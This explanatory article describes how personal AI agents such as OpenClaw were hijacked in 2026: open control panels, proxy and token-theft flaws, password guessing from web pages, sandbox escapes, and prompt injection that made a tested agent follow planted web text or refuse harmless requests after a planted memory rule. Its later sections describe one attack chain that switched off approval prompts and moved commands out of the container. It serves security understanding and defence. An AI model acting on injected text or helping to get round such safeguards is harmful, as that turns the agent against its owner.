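# Hijacking of exposed and misconfigured personal AI agents

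## What a personal AI agent holds and what a hijacker gains

A personal AI agent is a program that lets a language model act for one person. Its owner connects it to files, a command line, chat accounts and often a mailbox, which it uses to carry out requests, in many cases all day and unsupervised. Hijacking an agent means gaining control of it, its host computer or its credentials without the owner's consent. Outsiders began hijacking agents in early 2026, soon after such programs became popular, which raises the larger question of whether one operator could seize a great many agents and direct them as one.

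Most of the evidence concerns OpenClaw, the most widely used open-source agent of 2026, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project. Security reports from its first months use its earlier names. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found from the project's revision history that it started on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. It became CLAWDIS in December, Clawdbot in early January, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. In *Introducing OpenClaw*, Steinberger says he gave up "Clawd", a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, after a polite request from the company's lawyers. He dropped Moltbot because it "never quite rolled off the tongue".

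OpenClaw took off in late January after a post on the technology forum Hacker News, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By 30 January, Steinberger reported more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and two million visitors in one week. Willison noted 196,000 stars on 15 February, and by May *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) put the count above 330,000. A star is only a bookmark, so these figures measure attention and are weak evidence of how many agents were running. Another agent, Hermes from the company Nous Research, is also built around a long-running process that connects it to more than twenty messaging platforms, according to the company's *Gateway Internals*.

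### One message, from phone to reply

Joan, a hypothetical agent owner, keeps the books for a plumbing firm and runs OpenClaw on a cheap rented server. She messages it on Telegram from her phone to ask when the tile supplier's invoice is due.

1. The message reaches the gateway, the agent's long-running process, which holds the connections to all of Joan's chat services. The gateway checks who sent it. On the default settings of most chat services, a stranger would get a pairing code for Joan to approve, and no answer.
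2. The gateway assembles everything the model will need. The model keeps nothing from earlier conversations, so the package has to include the recent chat, the agent's general instructions, a list of its skills (add-ons, of which more below) and several text files about Joan and her preferences.
3. The gateway sends this package to the company that runs the model, along with Joan's API key, a secret string that gives access to a paid service and bills its owner.
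4. The model returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool. Here it requests a search of Joan's mailbox. The gateway runs the search, adds the result to the package and calls the model again, and so on until the model returns plain text.
5. The gateway sends that text to Joan's phone and writes a transcript to disk.

The model has no direct access to the mailbox or the disk. It produces text, and the gateway turns some of that text into actions. Anyone who can influence the package of text sent to the model therefore has some influence over what the agent does, and few checks limit that influence. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that commands on the host computer run without approval prompts by default, and defends this as a deliberate choice for an agent with one trusted owner. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, tools start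 in the agent's working folder but can reach the rest of the machine unless the owner switches on a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running tools.

Joan can also command the agent from its control panel, a web page where she can edit its files and change its settings. The panel connects to the gateway, which by default accepts connections only from the same machine and requires a secret, the gateway token, to prove that a command comes from the owner. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the owner must also approve each new device that connects from elsewhere.

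Joan's disk now holds much of what a thief would want. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists the gateway token, the login for her WhatsApp account, the credentials for her model provider, and access tokens for outside services, which let a program into an account without the password. The disk also holds transcripts, which may contain a password she once pasted into the chat, and files that shape the agent's behaviour. The gateway loads AGENTS.md, which contains operating instructions, and SOUL.md, a persona file that sets tone and limits, into every session. It loads MEMORY.md, a digest of lasting facts, only into private sessions. An outsider who can write to these files can give the agent instructions that persist across sessions.

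In early 2026 much of this was stored in plain text, a weakness that the Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* ranked as critical. OpenClaw's developers advise owners to encrypt the disk and block other users of the machine from accessing the folder. Both measures are sensible, but neither protects against a program running under Joan's own account, because it can read whatever the gateway can.

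### Three things to lose

An outsider can take control of Joan's computer, steal her credentials, or get her agent to follow the outsider's instructions, and any one of these can happen without the other two. A count of "hijacked agents" means little unless we know which of them happened.

Suppose Joan backs up her settings to a code-sharing site and forgets to make the copy private. A stranger finds her API key there and uses it to send his own requests to the model provider from his own machine, at her expense. This is known as LLMjacking. He hasn't changed her server or taken control of her agent, so she finds out only when the bill arrives, or when the agent stops because her account has hit its spending limit. She has to cancel the key to stop him, because it would still work after she reinstalled the agent.

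Or suppose the server also hosts an old blog that Joan has stopped updating. Someone breaks in through the blog and uses the server to mine cryptocurrency. The intruder has only the blog's restricted user account, which cannot open the agent's folder, so Joan keeps control of the keys and the agent. She sees a slow server and perhaps a complaint from the hosting company.

An agent can stop obeying its user without any break-in. Suppose Joan asks her agent to compare tile prices, and one shop's page contains an instruction written for AI models. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, in which OpenClaw fetched a web page with planted text and then printed a string the researchers had chosen instead of finishing the user's task. In a second test, the researchers planted a false rule in the agent's memory, and the agent kept refusing a harmless request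 in later sessions. These are single demonstrations with mild aims, so they show that such attacks can work but not how often they would. Joan might notice a strange answer, but if the planted text asked for something less visible, she might notice nothing. Changing her passwords would not remove a planted rule from the agent's memory file.

One loss often leads to another. An intruder who gets into Joan's user account on the server also gets the keys and the agent, which is why OpenClaw's developers tell owners to treat anyone who can modify the gateway's files as a trusted operator. An intruder who controls the agent also controls much of the computer, since the agent may run commands there. The access a stolen credential gives varies more. A model API key opens only the model account, while the gateway token gives access to the agent itself, though the approval of new devices should now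 stop a stranger who has only the token.

Joan's records may not help her much after a hijacking. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that when an agent runs a script that came with a skill, its log shows only a single command. The files the script read or deleted and the computers it contacted are recorded only if a separate program is monitoring the operating system.

### The ways in

An attacker can hijack an agent by five main routes, and different defences stop them. The owner may leave the control panel open to the internet without a working password, so that anyone who finds it can give orders. The defaults prevent this on an ordinary computer, but OpenClaw's *Security* notes that the container versions accept connections more widely and need a password from the start. A software flaw may let an outsider bypass the access token, and then only an update helps. The owner may install a malicious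 skill. A skill is an add-on made of written instructions and often code, and OpenClaw owners get many of theirs from ClawHub, a public marketplace where strangers publish them. The code runs with the agent's permissions, so the defence is to vet the skill beforehand or run it in a sandbox. A key may leak through a public backup or password-stealing malware, and whoever finds it can use it until the owner cancels it. Finally, an attacker may place text where the agent will read it.

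That last route is prompt injection, which no ordinary update closes. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which a website mistakes a visitor's input for a database command. Databases can prevent this by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but a language model has no such separation. The owner's request, the persona file and the text of a web page all reach it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user talks a model into producing something forbidden. In prompt injection the user is the victim, and may not have clicked on anything. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched by Microsoft, through which a specially written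 email could expose a company's data with no action by the recipient.

A successful injection can lead to theft when an agent meets the three conditions Willison (2025) gave in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: it has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. An attacker's text can then have the agent fetch the data and send it away. Removing any one condition prevents that theft. Joan's agent needs all three, because she installed it to read her mail and answer people. Willison was scornful of products that promise to catch 95 percent of such attacks, and rightly, because an attacker can rephrase and try again. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes why filters that look at one action at a time have trouble. Reading a file, compressing it and posting it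 to a website are each routine steps, but together they amount to theft if the file is the owner's private login key.

The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent with a command line faces other risks. Injected text could make it delete Joan's accounts or install a program, neither of which requires access to anything secret. OpenClaw's developers advise deciding first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and assuming that someone will manipulate the model anyway.

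### What a botnet needs, and what an agent would add

One hijacked agent affects Joan, while a botnet combines many compromised computers under one operator. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) mentions recent takedowns of botnets of up to 19 million machines. To build one, an operator needs a way in that works on thousands of machines without separate effort for each. The operator also needs persistence, meaning access that survives restarts and the owner's routine maintenance, and a command channel to send orders and receive results. Usually each infected machine reports to a central server, though in some botnets the machines pass orders to one another. Finally, the operator needs a use for the botnet that justifies the effort. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists cryptocurrency mining, ransomware and denial-of-service attacks, in which many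 machines flood a victim with traffic until it fails.

Agents could play a part in botnets in two different ways. In the scenario that Spira and colleagues worry about, the agent is only the means of entry. Text from the internet gets the agent to run a script, which installs a conventional bot. The computer is then part of an ordinary botnet, whether or not the agent keeps running. Antivirus software and network monitoring have a fair chance of catching this because there is a foreign program to find.

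Alternatively, the operator could leave the machine alone and use the agent itself as the bot. The agent loads its persona file in every session, so a line planted there would keep taking effect. The operator could send orders through a chat service or web page that the agent already uses. Besides processing power, the operator would gain the owner's model access and accounts, and could write to her customers in her name.

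Such a bot would be harder to spot than an infected home computer. Ordinary malware has to acquire permissions, and it can be detected because it does things the machine does not normally do. Joan has already given her agent permission to read files, run commands and send messages across most of her accounts. Its normal activity at three in the morning may well include reading her mail, fetching pages from websites it has never visited and sending long encrypted messages to a model provider. An attacker's traffic would look much the same, and the requests would appear to other services to come from Joan, with valid credentials.

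A hijacked agent would also be less reliable than ordinary malware in some respects. A conventional bot does the same thing each time it receives the same order, while a language model may refuse, misread the order or do something else, and every step costs money on an account that the owner can inspect. The agent may also lose its instructions. Ying and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that deleted its owner's entire inbox after the software condensed a long conversation and left out her instruction to delete nothing. A hijacker's orders could be lost the same way if they were only in the conversation.

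## Open control panels, January to May 2026

The easiest way to hijack a personal agent is through an open control panel. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, is a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems. In late January 2026 he searched for open panels using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. OpenClaw's panels had a recognisable page title, so a single search listed them within seconds.

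Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, and MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, put the number of exposed control panels in the hundreds. HackingPassion, a personal site, puts it at more than 1,800. It reports that eight had no authentication, 47 had working authentication, and the rest fell somewhere in between. Constantinescu (2026), in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*, also noted that many of the panels were properly secured.

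Some warnings confused exposed panels with panels that had no password. *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, an alert from the University of Hong Kong's ITS, reported more than 900 "unauthenticated" instances. That figure was probably a count of all exposed panels, including those that required a password. An exposed instance is an installation that answers connections from the public internet, whether or not it then requires a password. It is vulnerable if a flaw or setting could let an outsider in, and compromised only once an outsider has got in.

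O'Reilly warned that, on the few panels that really were open, an outsider could read the agent's complete configuration file, including every API key and access token, and download months of private messages and attachments from every connected chat service. The outsider could also write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, and send data out through services the agent already used, so that the theft looked like normal traffic. O'Reilly also pointed out that because the owner receives some information through the agent, whoever controls the agent can hide an incoming message or change a reply before the owner sees it. An intruder on Joan's panel could ask a customer to pay into a new bank account and then keep the customer's puzzled reply from reaching her.

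According to MITRE's record, dated 25 January, O'Reilly read the credentials for several connected services from a configuration file. He then typed requests into the panel's chat box, got the agent to use its skills, and gained root access (unlimited rights) inside the agent's container, a closed-off environment with its own file system. This was enough to take over the agent, but not the whole computer. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of the MITRE case file, labels the case an "exercise", meaning that a researcher was demonstrating a weakness and no criminal was involved.

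In an interview for 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, O'Reilly said that the kinds of flaws he had found, misconfigured authentication and exposed admin pages, were as old as the web. He praised Steinberger for fixing the problems without getting defensive and submitted some of the fixes himself.

### How the gateway mistook strangers for its owner

Every computer has a loopback address, which works only from inside that computer. If Joan's gateway listens on no other address, only programs on her server can connect to it. The gateway can therefore reasonably be less strict with connections from the loopback address.

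Suppose Joan wants to open the control panel from her office, so she puts a reverse proxy in front of the gateway. A reverse proxy, which many websites use, accepts requests from the internet and passes them to another program on the same machine. When a stranger visits her server's address, the proxy opens its own connection to the gateway. Because that connection comes from the loopback address, the gateway treats the stranger as a local user. Every visitor's request reaches the gateway this way, so its address check cannot distinguish Joan from anyone else.

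In *Caught in the Wild*, written for the company Pillar Security, Fogel and Cohen (2026) traced the error through the project's revision history. They found two weaknesses that made each other worse. The gateway treated connections through a proxy as local, and it required no credentials if the owner had set neither a token nor a password.

OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI* (2026), a documentation page from 22 January, describes a safeguard that blocks the gateway from listening beyond loopback without authentication. The safeguard did not cover Joan's proxy, which accepted outside connections while her gateway listened only on loopback. An owner could therefore keep the gateway on loopback, follow a common method for putting a service online, and end up with a control panel that anyone could access.

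The developers changed both behaviours on 26 January, the first after a report from O'Reilly. Proxies can add a line to each request giving the original visitor's address. The gateway stopped treating a connection as local if it contained such a line from a proxy that the owner had not listed as trusted. It also began to require a token or password by default. This second change matters more, because the first works only when the proxy adds the line, and some proxies do so only if the owner configures them to. The current rules are stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a gateway with a token or password refuses requests from a proxy on the same machine until the owner has listed that proxy.

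The same mistake remained in less prominent parts of the program. GitLab's advisory database describes it in the code that received messages from BlueBubbles, a program for relaying Apple's iMessages. That code accepted any request from the loopback address as genuine, so behind a proxy an outsider could send the agent fake messages without the password. The entry points to a release from February. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41403* (2026) records the same error in a viewer for comparing versions of files, in releases before 31 March. Each of these flaws exposed less than a whole control panel, but they suggest that the developers had assumed in many places that local connections could be trusted, and had to remove that assumption from each place separately.

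A fix in the code did not reach everyone either. João Cruz of the security-ratings company Bitsight noticed in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that the number of Moltbot instances kept rising after the project was renamed OpenClaw. He could not explain why people were still installing the old version. This worried him because the first release under the OpenClaw name was also the first whose release notes announced the removal of the mode without authentication.

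### What OpenClaw did by default

SecurityScorecard, another company that rates the security of organisations, blamed OpenClaw's default settings, which would mean that the developers were at fault and that nearly every owner was at risk, not only careless ones. According to Techzine, the company found that OpenClaw automatically listened on all network interfaces, including the public internet, and argued that the default should have been the local machine only.

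An ordinary OpenClaw installation already accepted connections only from the same machine by default. *Network exposure* and OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* both list this setting, called loopback, as the default. These pages describe the current program, not the January version, but reports from the time agree with them. At the end of January, the internet-scanning company Censys wrote in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that OpenClaw listened locally by default and that its documentation recommended an encrypted tunnel for remote use. Cruz went through the setup in early February and found that it asked the owner to choose between local access, wider access and a private network.

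SecurityScorecard's description does fit containers, which many people use to install software on servers. Inside a container, the loopback address belongs to the container and not to the computer around it, so even a browser on the same computer could not reach a gateway that listened only there. The setup script for Docker, the most common container software, therefore makes the gateway listen on all of the container's interfaces, as OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* explains. The script then connects a port on the computer to the one in the container. This usually exposes nothing to the internet on a laptop behind a home router, but it can expose the panel on a rented server with a public address. A firewall may not block this traffic, because Docker sends it through its own set of rules, so an owner who has blocked the port in the usual place may wrongly believe that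 it is closed.

The panel was local by default, with an important exception for containers, and most owners with a public panel outside a container had made it public themselves. Cruz gives a persuasive account of why. People wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, and online influencers recommended renting a cheap server, sometimes while warning viewers that the agent had no guardrails. An owner who chose wider access and opened the panel from home got an error, because the browser would not create a device identity over an unencrypted connection. The error message suggested using a private network or a browser on the server itself, neither of which the owner wanted, but it also named a setting that would turn the check off.

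Some owners changed that setting, and others put a proxy in front of the gateway. Those who changed the setting still had to supply a password or token, but Cruz found that the gateway accepted the single letter "a". The gateway now rejects blank secrets and the placeholder examples from the documentation. Its security audit warns about secrets shorter than 24 characters, but owners can still use them.

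### How many instances were exposed

Bitsight's general scans found almost 1,000 instances between the start of the year and 27 January. The daily number jumped by 177 percent overnight, just after Google searches for "clawdbot" peaked. Several organisations then began counting, and their results range from about 20,000 to half a million.

SecurityScorecard published a count of exposed OpenClaw instances in February and kept a live dashboard. Penligent's *Over 220,000 OpenClaw Instances Exposed to the Internet* traces that count through later news reports. In late March, Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks looked up the number of instances on Censys during an interview with VentureBeat, which Claw Times reposted. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) also used Censys, on 31 March, and got a very different count.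 AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* described a public "watchboard" that lists individual exposed instances. The May figures come from Shodan and ZoomEye, a similar search engine run from China.

| Date (2026) | Who counted | Result | Method | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Search for page titles | Panels visible from outside, most of which asked for a token |
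| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight (Cruz) | Over 30,000 | Daily scans of OpenClaw's default port | Distinct instances added up over 13 days |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Search that began with page titles | Instances, at 28,663 addresses |
| Later | SecurityScorecard's dashboard | 135,000, then over 220,000 | Running count | Detections, with or without a password |
| Late March | Maor (Claw Times) | Almost 500,000 | Censys lookup during an interview | Search results |
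| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Censys fingerprint of the program's responses | Instances that answered that day |
| Undated | Watchboard (AI Insight Log) | 250,586 | Public list | Entries, each with its login status and activity |
| May | Shodan | About 65,000 | Search engine index | Matching results in the index |
| May | ZoomEye | About 180,000 | Search engine index | Matching results in the index |

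Much of the disagreement arises because the counts cover different periods. Bitsight added up every distinct instance it saw over 13 days, while CyberDesserts counted those that responded on one day. People were trying OpenClaw on rented servers, deleting them and starting again, often at a new address. Someone who did this three times in a week could appear three times in a running total but at most once in a daily count. The watchboard records whether each entry is active, which suggests that some of its 250,586 entries are not. Search engines also keep results for a while after a machine goes offline.

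SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 instances at 28,663 IP addresses, or about 1.4 per address, but neither number is a count of people. One server can run several agents or offer the same panel on more than one port.

Scanners also recognise OpenClaw in different ways. Censys searched for the titles that the panel had carried under the project's two earlier names. By 31 January the project had been called OpenClaw for a day, so the search would have missed panels with the newest title. Searching for the browser-tab icon can find panels whose title has changed, but will also find modified copies of the program that kept the icon. Bitsight scanned only OpenClaw's default port, which is fast. But a reverse proxy normally answers on the standard web ports, so these scans would tend to miss the installations that O'Reilly's discovery concerned. Censys noted reports that many owners were using tunnels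 from the web company Cloudflare, which avoid exposing the server directly, but nobody had a reliable figure for how many.

Some of the instances were fakes. *Clawdbot Gateway Honeypot* describes a ready-made decoy, available by 30 January, that imitated OpenClaw's gateway. It answered all 32 kinds of request that its author had identified, and added small random delays and occasional errors to look real. It would fool a scanner that only reads a page title. It is unknown how many people ran one, but it would take a great many decoys to account for the larger totals.

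None of this easily explains why two Censys figures from late March differ by a factor of about eight. Maor said he had seen 230,000 instances a week earlier, so his figures imply a quarter of a million new ones in seven days, but CyberDesserts found that exposure had fallen sharply since its February peak. The lower figure, 63,070, is more reliable because it counts machines that gave OpenClaw's characteristic response on a known day. A loose search could produce the higher figure by matching pages that merely mention the program or by listing one machine many times. Shodan's figure of about 65,000 in May gives the lower count some support, although the two companies search in different ways.

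Tens of thousands of OpenClaw instances were probably reachable from the internet on a typical day between February and May. *ASTELD* (2026), a system for classifying autonomous agents, still used the higher late-March figure of more than 500,000 when it appeared in August.

### How many had a way in

Most of the panels that Censys found required a token before they would show or do anything. How well this keeps outsiders out depends on the token and on the software. The long random token that OpenClaw generates during setup is practically impossible to guess, but a token such as the letter "a" is easy to guess.

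SecurityScorecard judged 63 percent of the instances it observed to be vulnerable, which would be about 25,000 if the share held for all 40,214. It could do this without breaking into them, because until the end of March the panel sent its version number to any visitor, and a scanner could compare that number with a list of known flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41335* (2026) describes this leak. Techzine's report is consistent with this method. It says that the release of 29 January had fixed the flaws in question and that most of the instances were running older versions.

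An old version number means that a flaw is probably present, but an attacker may need more than that to use it. The best-known flaw of the period, CVE-2026-25253, required the owner to open a malicious link. Someone who had found Joan's panel would still have had to get Joan to open one. The attack went through the owner's own browser, so it could work just as well against an agent that no scanner could see. The flaw's presence is therefore weak evidence that exposing the panel increased the risk.

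*ASTELD* gives a narrower figure of more than 15,000 instances that outsiders could exploit directly through known remote code execution flaws, which let them run commands on the machine. That is 3 percent of the 500,000 in the same passage, far below the 63 percent, but the two shares measure different things and the 500,000 total is probably much too high. If the 15,000 is right and the true total was nearer 63,000, almost a quarter of exposed instances were open to direct attack. That range is too wide to support any confident statement about the typical exposed agent.

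### How many were attacked

SecurityScorecard also linked 549 of the instances it found, or 1.4 percent, to earlier breach activity. These could include some hijacked agents, but the link alone cannot show which. OpenClaw had been popular for only a couple of weeks, and an earlier breach may have had nothing to do with the agent. Cloud providers reassign addresses from one customer to another, so the breach may have involved a previous user. It may also have happened through other software on the same machine, as with the neglected blog on Joan's server.

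Shruti Gandhi of the investment firm Array VC reported 7,922 attacks over one weekend after she began using OpenClaw, according to Rekt News. Any server with a public address receives steady automated login attempts, whatever software it runs. It is therefore impossible to tell how many of the attacks involved her agent without knowing what the requests were for and whether any succeeded.

Better evidence comes from a honeypot, a decoy set up to record attacks, that Fogel and Cohen put online in late January. It imitated OpenClaw's gateway and received its first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection. Others bypassed the model and targeted the gateway directly, which makes sense because the gateway carries out any command it accepts, so there is no need to manipulate the model.

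In one session, a visitor first checked that the gateway was running, then asked for a list of its agents and their conversations, and then requested the configuration file, which contains the credentials. The visitor later asked about models, skills and scheduled tasks. Other visitors requested the chat history. Several asked to use an older version of the gateway's protocol, apparently to find a gateway without the January fixes. In about 16 percent of all requests, visitors asked which other devices were connected to the gateway, information an intruder might use to move from one machine to the next.

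Fogel and Cohen concluded that the attackers had read OpenClaw's source code. This is convincing for some attackers, whose requests used the gateway's own commands correctly, but not for all. By Fogel and Cohen's own analysis, the attempts to run commands on the machine used a format that the gateway does not support. Those requests would have failed against any real installation. Fogel and Cohen suspected that the sender had added OpenClaw's file locations to a tool built for a flaw in another AI program.

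They also suggested that attackers who were looking for old versions must be finding them, but attackers might keep looking without success because probing takes almost no effort. The traffic came from only seven addresses, and one of them sent 67 percent of it. The addresses might have belonged to seven people or to one person with several servers. A few could have belonged to other researchers, although a researcher counting gateways would not need anyone's configuration file. The decoy shows that by the end of January someone was systematically trying to steal credentials from OpenClaw gateways, but not how often this worked on real ones.

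There is less evidence of successful attacks. In *Clawdbot (Moltbot)*, written for the security company Intruder, Marr reported that the company had observed compromised instances at several cloud providers within about a week. This is the most direct report of successful attacks, and it comes from a company whose business is monitoring such systems. It supports the claim that attackers compromised some exposed agents in January, but not an estimate of how many. MITRE was more cautious on 9 February. It classed the theft of credentials from an agent's configuration as a technique that someone had demonstrated, not one that attackers had used in practice.

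The lack of confirmed victims is less reassuring because victims are unlikely to notice the theft. An intruder can open an unprotected panel, copy the configuration file and leave without changing anything on the machine. If the thief uses a key from that file, the owner may get an unexpected bill from the model provider, but the bill won't show where the key was stolen.

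## Software flaws that gave outsiders control, January to May 2026

Owners who kept their control panels off the public internet were still at risk, because OpenClaw had flaws that could let an outsider take over the gateway. The best known is listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

### A link that gave away the gateway token

OpenClaw's control panel let a link supply the address of the gateway it would connect to. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) traces the flaw to three steps, each harmless alone. The panel saved the gateway address from the link. It then connected to that address as soon as the page loaded, without asking the owner. To open the connection, it sent the gateway token, which the browser had stored when the owner last logged in.

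An attacker could therefore write a link that opened Joan's panel but named the attacker's server as the gateway. If she clicked it, her browser would send her token to the attacker. Checking the address first might not have helped her much, because the link did lead to her panel.

The security company depthfirst found the flaw with an automated system that audits code, and another person reported it separately. If the panel was open to the internet, as Joan's was, the thief could log in with the stolen token. But most people ran OpenClaw on their own computers, where the gateway accepted only local connections, so a remote thief could not connect to it even with the token.

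### How a website reached a private computer

Suppose Martin runs OpenClaw on his laptop and has never exposed it to anyone. An attacker cannot connect to its gateway directly, but Martin's browser can, because it runs on the same machine. If Martin visits a malicious web page, code in the page can make his browser open the connection.

Browsers defend against this with the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from freely interacting with another site. The policy does not cover WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that both ends can send messages at any time. The control panel uses a WebSocket to communicate with the gateway. When a page opens one, the browser only adds a label, called the origin, with the address of the page's site. The program at the other end has to check that label, and the researcher at depthfirst found that OpenClaw's gateway did not.

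He combined the two flaws in one malicious page. The page first opened Martin's panel in a background window with the altered link, which sent the token to the attacker. It then opened a WebSocket from Martin's browser to the gateway on his laptop and presented the stolen token. The developers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), also describes the browser as a bridge, but names only the unchecked link as the root cause. The unchecked link exposed the token, but using it on a private machine also depended on the missing origin check. That missing check caused another problem a few weeks later.

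The attacker now had the owner's rights, including the right to change the safety settings. OpenClaw could require the owner's approval before running a dangerous command, and it could confine commands to a container. In the demonstration, one request to the gateway turned off the approval requirement, a second moved commands out of the container and onto the computer itself, and a third ran a command there. All this took milliseconds, and the victim saw no approval prompt. These safeguards limit a misbehaving agent, but the owner can switch them off, so the attacker did not need to find a flaw in the container.

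MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The score, known as CVSS, combines how hard an attack is with how much damage it does, but does not measure how likely an attack is. This attack works over the internet, needs no account and gives complete control, but the victim has to click on something. Without that requirement, the score would be 9.8.

OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The panel now asks the owner to confirm any new gateway address before it connects. This stops the silent theft of the token, though an owner who confirms without reading would still lose it. The update doesn't protect owners whose tokens were already stolen, so depthfirst told those who suspected a leak to replace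 theirs.

SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover* describes later, stricter checks. The gateway began to reject connections whose origin was missing or invalid, and accepted those from the panel's own address, the same computer, or sites the owner had listed. Some owners' tokens were still easy to reach in the browser. GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026), an advisory from 9 March, explains that the Mac app had been putting the gateway token and password into the panel's web address, and that the panel then copied the token into storage that scripts could read.

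### Guessing the password from a web page

On 26 February the security company Oasis Security published details of another attack, later nicknamed ClawJacked, that let a website take over a local agent. Its *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes a page that opens a WebSocket to the gateway on the visitor's computer and tries one password after another, without needing a stolen token.

A program that accepts passwords normally slows down or blocks anyone who keeps getting them wrong. OpenClaw did this too, but it exempted connections from the same computer and did not log their failed attempts. A browser makes local connections for whatever page is open, so a web page could keep guessing the password. Once it guessed correctly, the page could register itself as a new device, which the gateway approved without asking the owner because the connection was local. The page could then give the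 agent orders, read its settings and logs, and list the other devices connected to it. The same mistake of trusting local connections had let strangers in through a proxy in January.

Oasis Security wrote that any website could take control of a developer's agent with no user interaction. The software's developers, however, called the problem "serious, but conditional" in the advisory reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026). The attack worked only if the owner visited the malicious page, had chosen a password instead of a token, and had picked one that an attacker could guess in a feasible time.

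The flaw was a real danger to people who had replaced OpenClaw's random token with a memorable password, and nobody has reported how many had. Oasis Security managed hundreds of guesses per second. At 500 per second, a web page left open for a little over three minutes could try a dictionary of 100,000 common passwords. Trying every combination of eight random lowercase letters would take about 13 years.

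The developers shipped a fix in version 2026.2.25 within a day. It checked the origin of browser connections from outside the panel, which the earlier checks had missed. It also limited password guesses from web pages, even on the same computer, and stopped automatically approving such pages as devices. The fix exempted connections forwarded by a trusted proxy, for owners who let a proxy handle the login. In March the developers closed that route because a website could use it to get administrator access, as OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) records. According to GCVE (2026), an attacker could also get around the limit on password guesses with fake device tokens until version 2026.3.31.

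Another March flaw has one of the highest scores of the period, 9.9, but was harder to use than the score suggests. According to VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026), someone who could approve new devices but was not an administrator could approve one with full control, because the gateway did not check whether the approver had the rights the device requested. To use the flaw on an agent with one user, like Joan's, a stranger would first have to obtain the right to approve devices. The flaw mattered more where several people shared a gateway.

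### Claw Chain and the sandbox

In May the data-security company Cyera announced four flaws under the name *Claw Chain* (2026). The developers had already fixed them in April, in version 2026.4.22. To start the chain, an attacker must already have code running inside the agent's sandbox. That code could come from a malicious skill or from a prompt injection that gets the agent to run a script.

The most serious of the four, CVE-2026-44112, let that code write to files outside the sandbox. Before writing to a file, the program checked that it was in the permitted folder. In the brief gap between the check and the write, the attacker's code could replace the file with a symbolic link, which points to another file, and the program would write to that other file instead. An attacker could use this to change the gateway's settings or install a program that would restore access later. The same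 flaw in how the program read files, CVE-2026-44113, let an attacker read files outside the sandbox.

CVE-2026-44115 was a flaw in how the agent checked commands against the list its owner allows. The check treated part of a command as plain text, but the shell, which runs the commands, filled in values there. A command that looked harmless could therefore return an API key. Cyera presents this mainly as a leak of secrets, but VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-44115* (2026) records that the attacker could also run commands the owner had not approved.

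The last flaw, CVE-2026-44118, was in the part of the gateway that offers tools to other programs on the same computer. Each request carried a label stating whether it came from the owner, and the gateway relied on that label, so any local program with a valid access token could claim the owner's rights. The gateway now issues separate tokens to owners and others and uses only the token to determine whether a request comes from the owner, according to Corgea's *OpenClaw*.

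In Cyera's scenario, the attacker copies out secrets and files, then gains the owner's rights, and finally writes something to disk to keep the access open.

The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* places the flaws in OpenShell, one of the sandboxes available for OpenClaw, and in the service for local programs. The two file flaws therefore affected the more careful owners, who had turned on a sandbox and trusted it to contain a malicious skill. Joan had no sandbox, so a malicious skill on her server could read and write the gateway's files without exploiting any flaw.

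The number of exposed instances that Cyera cites in its warning is a poor measure of the danger because an attacker cannot start the chain just by connecting to a gateway.

The severity scores for these flaws should also be read with caution. The change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) shows that the flaw's score rose from 5.3 to 9.6 out of 10 on 13 May, two days before Cyera's announcement. The flaw had not changed, but the assessors now judged it easier to exploit and its effects wider.

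### Which flaws could work against thousands of agents

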